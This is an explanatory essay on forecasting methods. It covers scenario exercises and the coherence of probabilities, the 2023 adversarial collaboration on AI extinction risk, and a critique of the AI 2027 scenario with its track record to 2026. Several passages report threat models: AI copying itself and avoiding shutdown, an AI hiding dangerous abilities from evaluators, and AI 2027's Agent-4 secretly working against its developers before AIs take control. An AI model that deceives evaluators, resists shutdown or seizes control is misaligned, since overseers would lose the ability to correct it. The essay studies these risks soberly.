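Hedgehogs dismissed stories that didn't fit their theories. A hedgehog who believed that rich democracies do not break up could give every kind of Canadian break-up a low probability for that reason alone. This forecast was accurate because Canada held together. In 1988, a hedgehog who was just as sure that communist parties never give up power would have wrongly dismissed stories about the end of the Soviet Union with equal confidence.

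The two groups also corrected their mistakes differently. LeCompte reports that when they learned that their probabilities were incoherent, hedgehogs tended to return to the forecasts they had made before the exercise, and foxes tended to move towards the relative probabilities they had given during it. The hedgehogs therefore kept whatever accuracy they had started with, while the foxes' final answers were still partly inflated.

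### Making the numbers add up

Scenario exercises commonly end by requiring participants to adjust their probabilities until they total 1. Scaling them all in proportion makes them consistent but can worsen the forecast.

An imaginary expert starts by giving Canada an 80 percent chance of staying together and a 20 percent chance of breaking up. The expert then considers four kinds of break-up and gives each of them 20 percent, without lowering the estimate for staying together. The estimates now add up to 160 percent. Dividing each by 1.6, so that they add up to 100 percent, gives staying together 50 percent and each kind of break-up 12.5 percent.

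| | Stays together | Breaks up | Total | Brier score if Canada stays together | Brier score if Canada breaks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| After the exercise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | not scored | not scored |
| After rescaling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Canada stayed together, so this expert's Brier score would have worsened from 0.04 to 0.25 even though the final probabilities were coherent. Rescaling shrinks all five estimates by the same proportion, but the error may be only in the four estimates for break-up.

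The expert could instead keep the original 20 percent for break-up and split it evenly among the four kinds, at 5 percent each. These probabilities also total 1, and the forecast would still score 0.04. Hedgehogs did something like this when they returned to their earlier forecasts. This repair is better if the exercise only made break-up more vivid, but worse if it revealed a route to secession that the expert had missed.

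Suppose the expert makes the same adjustment on many similar questions, and change occurs in a proportion *p* of them. The original forecasts will have an average score of 0.04 + 0.60*p*, and the rescaled ones will always score 0.25. The two are equal when *p* = 0.35, so the exercise improves this expert's accuracy only if the changes happen more than 35 percent of the time.

### What scenario planners can reply

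Planners can object that none of this tests what scenarios are for. *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), a report from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight center, describes its futures as plausible but not guaranteed, and not as a forecast. The futurist Herman Kahn wanted scenarios to provide "ersatz experience", according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). When nuclear weapons were new, there were no earlier nuclear crises to learn from. Officials who had imagined one might react faster and recognize the early signs, even if the scenario they had rehearsed was very unlikely. On this view, a scenario in which Canada breaks up isn't a failure just because Canada stayed together.

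This is a good reply as long as preparing is cheap. Suppose a Montreal company would save $20 million by being ready for Quebec's secession. A $1 million contingency plan is worth having if the chance of secession is above 5 percent, so the company should write one whether the chance is 20 percent or 50 percent. But if being ready means moving the head office to Toronto for $8 million, the chance has to be above 40 percent. An executive whose estimate rose from 20 percent to 50 percent after a scenario exercise would then move the office, while one who still believed the original 20 percent would stay. A planner may decline to give probabilities, but the company needs at least a rough one to decide whether to move.

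Planners also say that scenarios widen what people consider. Collins concludes that the exercise confused the foxes and failed to open the minds of the hedgehogs, who needed it more. But an expert whose probability estimate didn't change may still have learned something. A hedgehog might still give secession a 10 percent chance but have thought for the first time about how Canada and Quebec would divide the national debt. Researchers would have to test that kind of readiness directly, for example by having people respond to a simulated crisis.

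Readiness also depends on somebody acting on the scenario. Axios notes that the United States and other countries failed to anticipate and respond to COVID-19 despite many warnings of such a pandemic in reports and war games over the previous twenty years. Those countries might have done even worse without the warnings.

The weakest claim made for scenarios is that they cure overconfidence, though consultants often sell them that way. The imaginary expert who lowered the probability of Canada's survival from 80 to 50 percent became less confident but also less accurate. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Peter Scoblic on thinking about the future, includes the complaint that some planners act as though nothing could be known about the future. Planners who talk this way give clients no reason to rank one scenario below another.

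LeCompte reports a better result for scenarios about the past. When experts reconsidered the conditions at the time of a forecast, hindsight bias shrank among both foxes and hedgehogs, and their memories of their forecasts moved part of the way back to what they had actually predicted. This is firmer evidence of improvement than the later dates and weaker correlations in the study of the West, because the memories could be checked against the original forecasts. Tetlock still recommended the practice in 2015 as a way for people to recover their earlier ignorance. But remembering their earlier views more accurately doesn't necessarily make people better at judging how likely the alternatives were.

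### Two countries that did not change much

Canada remained one country, and Japan's economy neither collapsed nor returned to the boom of the 1980s. LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raised its judged probability more when it involved change than when it preserved the status quo. Any method with that effect would have looked inaccurate in these two cases. The exercises also produced too few outcomes to say much about accuracy, as did the earlier forecasts for three countries.

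If Quebec had narrowly voted "yes" in 1995 and then seceded, foxes who had raised their estimates would have looked farsighted, even though their reasoning was the same. In the example above, the rescaled forecast would have scored better than the original (0.25 against 0.64). The evidence that the exercise made experts incoherent is much stronger than the evidence about their accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 2.09 are wrong however Quebec voted.

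There is still some reason to expect the loss of accuracy to recur. In Tetlock's main study, according to LeCompte, forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did this more than dilettantes. An exercise that makes change seem even likelier will usually make such forecasters less accurate. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock imagines two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup, which makes good television. The other sees forces both for and against change and thinks the status quo will probably continue.

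National borders are especially stable. *Long range subjective probability*, by Tetlock and others, returns to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully scored until 2022. It treats both borders and countries' nuclear status as things that rarely change. Countries break up far less than 35 percent of the time, the rate the imaginary expert would need.

Even if countries rarely break up, forecasts that favor the status quo can do badly in a particular decade. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up in the early 1990s. Had Tetlock run scenario exercises on those three countries in 1988, the foxes' openness might have become the book's most admired result. A fair test would need many questions, chosen before anyone knew the answers and without regard to how dramatic they seemed. Researchers would randomly assign experts either to write scenarios before forecasting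 or only to forecast, and then compare the two groups' scores.

### Later evidence on training and decomposition

The forecasting tournaments Tetlock helped to run from 2011 to 2015 partly did this, since they covered many questions over several years. Scenario planners sometimes doubt that unique events have meaningful probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, and argue that better methods can make forecasts of unique geopolitical events more accurate.

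The tournaments included a milder form of scenario training. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario lessons covered the forces driving events, hidden assumptions, and best and worst cases. They also taught forecasters to avoid the main error of the Canadian exercise by making the probabilities of all the options total 100 percent.

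Collins says there is little evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, and calls the tournament training a rare exception. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, criticize earlier studies for relying on single tasks and on lessons as short as ten or fifteen minutes, which made it hard to see whether any improvement lasted. The tournaments could check forecasters' accuracy over a much longer period.

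The training's success is only weak evidence that writing scenarios helps forecasters. Each course taught several things, and a forecaster who learned both to imagine a worst case and to make probabilities add up to 100 percent may have benefited only from the second lesson. The improvement also doesn't contradict the Canadian result, because Tetlock's experts had worked through a large set of branches before anyone asked them to make their probabilities consistent.

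Breaking a question into parts need not inflate the total if the expert judges the forks in the tree instead of the finished stories. For Quebec, the expert could estimate the chance that separatists win the provincial election, then the chance that they hold a referendum if they win, then the chance of a "yes" vote if they hold one, and finally the chance that Quebec actually leaves after a "yes". With invented numbers, the chance of secession by this route is

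0.50 × 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.108.

If the probabilities of the options at each fork add up to 1, the probabilities of all the stories in the tree will too. The method suits Quebec because there was hardly any realistic way for it to leave Canada that the tree didn't include. It would suit a diplomatic crisis less well, since the expert could easily omit a route.

Small errors can still compound. An expert who is 10 percentage points too optimistic about the separatists at every fork will get 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.208, nearly twice the original figure. Averaging several experts' forecasts would not help much if they all leaned the same way. Long time horizons also limit how well any method can forecast. Tetlock said in 2015 that on questions about five years ahead, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. He still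 thought it was worth watching for early signs that a scenario was coming true.

The forks already provide a list of such signs. After Quebec's separatists won the provincial election in September 1994, an expert using the numbers above could have replaced the 0.50 with 1, raising the chance of secession from about 11 percent to about 22 percent. Once the government had called the referendum, the chance would have been 0.45 × 0.60, or 27 percent. The expert's estimate would then rise because of events in Quebec, and someone who had never read a scenario could check each step.

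## A structured debate between experts who disagree about AI risk

Twenty-two people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) would wipe out humanity spent eight weeks in spring 2023 looking for early signs that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, ran the project as an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024), and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

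The disagreement had emerged in a forecasting tournament the Institute held in 2022. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worrying. The 2023 project therefore gave a smaller group more time and more help understanding each other.

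### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to give a figure above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

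The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's views. The skeptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

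The debate may not have caused even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI was in the news every day.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's list of the opposing arguments largely matched the list its opponents gave. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. That seems right, although people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

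The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the two groups still gave medians of 32 percent and 1 percent. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* pointed out that AI could have extremely bad effects without causing extinction, and thought such outcomes perhaps five times as likely. Someone who expects AI to seize power but leave most people alive would answer both questions like a skeptic.

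### What a question is worth

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible early signs, which they called cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these and about an hour on each of four questions. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened.

A question is valuable if its answer would change someone's estimate a lot and if both answers are reasonably likely. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this by how much the answer should improve a person's forecast of catastrophe. If a person's estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the expected improvement is

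*D* = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of the question is the average of *D* over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of catastrophe would be 28 percent if this happened and 15.7 percent if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the value of the question is

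0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

An oracle who told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so this question is worth about 2 percent as much. That was typical of the concerned group's better questions. The median value of each participant's best question, as a share of an oracle's value, is 5.3 percent for the concerned group and 9.5 percent for the skeptics.

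The researchers also calculated how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between each skeptic and each concerned participant, because a question can be valuable to both sides without bringing them together. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

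The median pair on this question, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how the calculation works:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

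The researchers combine the two estimates of the finding's probability by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22 percent. The expected gap is then about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points, roughly 1 point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35 percent.

Measured in percentage points, all of this narrowing comes from using a probability below Yael's own 31.5 percent. At 31.5 percent, Yael's two possible estimates average 22.9 percent, which is Yael's starting estimate. The same is true of any coherent forecaster, because someone who expects to be more worried later should already be more worried. One skeptic noticed this during the project. After guessing a 50 percent chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, the skeptic decided to raise it tenfold immediately.

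### The signs each side would believe

These are the median answers to some of the more valuable questions. For comparison, the groups initially put the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent and 0.10 percent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
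| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution for making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The researchers think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable. But if everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds, the first person to do so will need another reason.

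The concerned group's estimate stayed at 25 percent given the evaluators' finding, but its members disagreed widely. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points, while one, Ume, would go from 60 percent down to 3. Ume reasoned that a hostile AI clever enough to do these things would probably hide them, so an AI that showed them to evaluators was probably safe. Participants in the two groups also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a year by 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference.

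Several popular topics, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring companies to test AI before deployment, had no value for the median member of either group.

### Where each side puts the burden of proof

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

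Many skeptics thought that robots would lag behind software, that businesses would adopt AI slowly and that people would react to early signs of danger. They also saw no strong reason to expect AI to develop goals that required killing everyone. The concerned group thought that an AI with almost any ambitious goal might want resources that humans control.

The groups disagreed less about the long term. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the skeptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people miserable within the next thousand years. The concerned group expected most of this risk to fall before 2100.

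Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broader beliefs about how the world changes. The skeptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much smarter.

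Whether experts treat survival or catastrophe as the default can determine their estimate of the risk. If catastrophe requires five steps with even chances, like the imagined story about Mozart, its probability is about 3 percent, but if survival requires five such steps, the probability of catastrophe is about 97 percent. Teshi, a concerned participant, described the two sides as reasoning from "default-success" and "default-failure". Neither calculation is better until someone shows which outcome needs the long chain of events.

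### A resemblance to the historians

In Tetlock's correlational studies of history, experts disagreed less about whether an event could have gone differently than about what would have followed. The AI experts show a similar pattern. If an AI catastrophe by 2100 requires powerful AI, the groups' final estimates imply that the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is about 23 percent for the concerned group and 0.13 percent for the skeptics. Almost all of the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe therefore concerns the connecting principle, which here is how likely powerful AI is to lead to catastrophe.

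The comparison is limited partly because these are forecasts, and some will have an answer by 2030, unlike a counterfactual about 1914. The organizers also chose people because they disagreed, which makes the link between broad beliefs and risk estimates look stronger than it would among experts in general. And they didn't experimentally vary anyone's theory, so, as with the surveys of historians, they can't show that beliefs about slow change caused the low estimates.

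The project's results give little sign that dividing outcomes inflated the totals. In a survey of eleven possible futures, the medians for three kinds of AI-caused extinction add up to about 0.05 percent for the skeptics and 15.5 percent for the concerned group. Both sums are below the groups' estimates for existential catastrophe, which also includes permanent collapse. The futures didn't overlap, and participants seem to have known that their answers should total 100 percent. This is only a rough check, because the medians of separate answers need not add up to the median of the total.

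### Does staying apart show bias?

Two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree, like the conservative and the liberal who read the document about Reagan. So experts who barely change their forecasts after 80 hours of argument aren't necessarily protecting their beliefs. Correct responses can even widen a disagreement. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned expert puts it at 25 percent, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic should move to 0.2 percent and the concerned expert to 40 percent. The gap grows from about 25 points to about 40, although neither has made a mistake. Moving the skeptic to 20 percent would take evidence about 250 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

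Eight weeks of discussion could hardly supply evidence that strong, because the participants mostly exchanged arguments about events that had not happened. The skeptics also could not coherently consider a large increase in their estimates likely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot coherently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent.

The two sides could disagree without contradicting Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, probably because they started with different probabilities. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, the theorem applies to rational people who start with identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current ones. Even among the skeptics, the final estimates ranged from 0.0001 percent to 2 percent, a factor of 20,000. Such a spread suggests that many of the starting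 points rested on little evidence, but it doesn't show which ones were wrong.

Small changes are also common in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent that they had not, and 41 percent that it was complicated.

There is better evidence that participants predicted their own reactions poorly. Concerned forecasters often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some substantially lowered their estimates that spring because of policy news. Asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters, the second much larger than the first, they gave a median estimate of 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent an hour. These inconsistencies make the value calculations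 less reliable, but they don't show that anyone was defending a theory.

Organizers could test for bias by repeating Tetlock's archive experiment with reports on an AI model in place of the documents. Skeptics would show a double standard if they criticized the same method more when the model looked dangerous than when it looked safe, and concerned participants would show one if they did the reverse.

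### What has changed since 2023

AI has advanced faster than either side of the 2022 tournament expected. Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favors the experts slightly, but it should not have moved the estimates of catastrophe much, because in 2023 the median participant in each group said that even an AI solving novel mathematical problems would make little difference to the risk.

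The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence roughly as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all non-physical work. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

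The two groups also moved closer on how much AI will matter. They rated this on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters' average rose more.

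This does not show that the disagreement about catastrophe has narrowed. The published highlights include no probabilities of catastrophe, and an invention as important as agriculture could be good or bad. Nearly 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts. The two sides of the 2023 debate had also agreed that powerful AI was likely this century, but their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 100.

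The panel's experts also include leading AI scientists, economists and people from industry, whereas the organizers of the 2023 debate looked for people who were worried about AI risk. The gap from that debate could therefore remain even if this panel's experts and superforecasters agree. To find out whether it has narrowed, the Institute would have to ask the original 22 participants to estimate the risk of catastrophe again.

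## AI 2027 and what a detailed AI scenario is evidence for

The participants in the 2023 debate exchanged arguments and probabilities. Two years later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. The scenario begins with unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 and reaches AI that far outperforms the best humans at every mental task by December 2027. One of its five authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and another, Eli Lifland, is a leading competitive forecaster.

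### One story with a fork in it

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival a few months behind it. OpenBrain trains a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each to speed up research on the next. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI, and in January 2027 they improve three times as fast. China steals one of the systems. In the autumn of 2027, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

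At this point the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and AI systems eventually take control from humans. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to safer methods and humans stay in charge. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that the authors worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

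The authors wrote forward from the present, asking at each point what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Separate forecasts cover computing power, security, the goals that AI might develop, the arrival of superhuman programming and the speed of progress after that. To forecast that speed, they estimated how long each advance would take human researchers alone, then shortened those times to account for help from AI.

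*AI 2027* says that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Writing out the whole picture made Lifland and his coauthors notice questions they had missed, and sometimes changed their view of how likely something was. Concrete predictions also let critics say where they think the story goes wrong, and let everyone check years later who was right. Lifland adds that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. That helps the writers, but it should make readers careful, since students also judged a flood more likely when the description included an earthquake.

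### How likely the authors thought it was

AI 2027 presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI of this kind, but their median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because a stage of research can run over by much more than it can finish early. Suppose each of five stages most likely takes four months but takes six on average. The most likely times add up to 20 months, while the average total is 30. A scenario written by repeatedly choosing what will most likely happen next will therefore tend to reach its ending too early.

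The same method can also make a story too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month the best guess is that nothing strange will happen. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³³ = 0.63.

AI 2027 was therefore meant to include some surprises, although any particular surprise is improbable. It also had to give the AI systems specific goals, and Lifland recalls giving the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

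### Eight lottery tickets

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls the scenario a "house of improbable longshots". He grants that it is vivid and that its authors are worth listening to, but is reminded of the Linda problem and complains that they give no probabilities for other futures. He thought it unlikely that reliable AI agents would be advancing AI research by the end of 2025, and everything later in the story depends on that. To show how quickly such doubts add up, he supposes that the dark ending needs eight independent conditions, each with a 5 percent chance:

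0.05⁸ = 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 26 billion.

Marcus is right to apply the conjunction fallacy here, because *AI 2027* is mostly elaboration. How far its many steps lower the probability of the whole story depends heavily on the probability given to each one:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Five steps | Eight steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
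| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000003 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

Marcus chose 5 percent for the sake of argument and calls it generous. His assumption that the conditions are independent affects the combined probability even more. If they were independent, someone who had watched the first seven come true would still have to give the eighth a 5 percent chance. Few people would reason that way about AI. Someone who saw AI take over programming, then research, would become less confident that the next step was beyond it.

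The figure also concerns one particular ending. Lifland and his interviewer agree that many of the story's details are unlikely, as they would be in any detailed description of the future, even an accurate one. In 1913, an account of the following year that included a wrong turn, a stopped car and an assassin standing beside it would have seemed extremely improbable, but that was no reason to think a European war improbable.

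Marcus also claims that the entire timeline moves back if one step is late, and that the entire scenario falls apart if one step fails. These claims do not fit together well. A late step changes the date but may not change the outcome. A step that never happens undermines the scenario more, but only if the outcome depends on that step. For example, OpenBrain could lose control of its own AI even if China never stole anything.

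### The opposite mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to the error of reaching a tiny probability by multiplying the probabilities of several stages. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee for president. Silver gave Trump, who went on to win the nomination, a 2 percent chance, which is equivalent to about 52 percent for each stage.

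*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes a passage that attributes the error partly to multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Someone judging Trump's chances at the party convention should have imagined a Trump who had already won the spring primaries, not the one they knew the previous August.

The difference can be large. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI progress is generally fast. In a fast world, each of five steps has a 90 percent chance, and in a slow world each has a 20 percent chance. Before anything happens, any one step has a probability of

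0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41.

Multiplying five of these gives 0.41⁵, or about 0.012. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and the correct answer is

0.30 × 0.90⁵ + 0.70 × 0.20⁵ = 0.18,

about fifteen times as much.

People also hesitate to give any stage a very high probability, because it sounds overconfident. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that in late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. That might have meant an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of surviving the convention if he did. Without a market behind it, the 90 percent would have sounded rash. The essay also warns that skeptics are tempted to list more stages, and that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find the result especially convincing.

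The reply to Yudkowsky is that multiplying gives the right answer, however small, if every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Long plans usually do fail. Anyone who accuses a skeptic of the multiple-stage fallacy should therefore be able to name a step that the outcome doesn't need, or one whose probability is too low. Trump's nomination is also only one case, and a forecaster who correctly gives 50 unrelated events a 2 percent chance each should expect about one of them to happen.

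### Many routes to catastrophe

Writers on AI risk often list several ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe instead of telling one story. This is unpacking, and its arithmetic runs the other way. If there are five independent routes, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

A story with ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8, also has a probability of about 0.1. So a reader can, without contradiction, dismiss each of five such stories as unlikely and still think there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will come true.

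*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that a list like this can also inflate the combined probability. If a reader gives each of five independent routes a probability of 0.15 when the right figure is 0.10, the chance that at least one occurs rises from 0.41 to 0.56. Experts' estimates were inflated in the same way when they unpacked the missile crisis.

The routes are rarely independent either. Suppose all five require AI to have goals that conflict with ours, which has a probability of 0.5, and that each route then has a probability of 0.2. Each still has a 0.1 chance overall, but the combined chance falls to

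0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 0.34.

If the five routes are five descriptions of the same event, the combined chance is only 0.1. Anyone who lists catastrophes should therefore say what they have in common.

*AI 2027* branches only once, at the committee's vote. Both branches assume that superhuman AI is arriving in 2027, and neither covers a future in which progress stalls or takes another twenty years. Readers of the pruned diagram of reasons why a car won't start neglected the missing branches. A reader of *AI 2027* may likewise wonder which of the two endings is more likely and forget that most of its authors' median dates were later than 2027.

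### A curve that reaches infinity

Arithmetic about the whole story doesn't show whether any particular step is plausible. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) closely examines one step, the forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, reports finding the model fairly simple, at about 300 lines of code, and its authors open to criticism.

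The model uses time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes the main target as the assumption that this length might grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. To see why this matters, suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

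6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after five years whether it starts at one minute or one day. In a model like this, the assumed shape of the curve largely determines the date, and measurements of what AI can do today matter much less than they seem to.

Lifland released an updated model in June 2025. titotal thought that it met some of the objections but that "the majority still stand". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came somewhat closer to the critics' view. They write that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. They now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

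The new method leaves the date uncertain, but readers can easily check it and see which estimate they dispute. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the multiple minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the multiple reached 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months the date would be November 2027, and with 7 months it would be early 2029.

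Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement would be much better evidence if a separate team had chosen the inputs for each method.

### The record up to December 2026

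*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario's events span the 32 months from its publication to December 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, they would take 49 months and end in May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the figure to 75 percent in July and to between 70 and 90 percent in August.

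These are some of the individual predictions:

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
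| China merges its AI projects | Begins in mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| Leading company secure against major criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Not by August 2026 |
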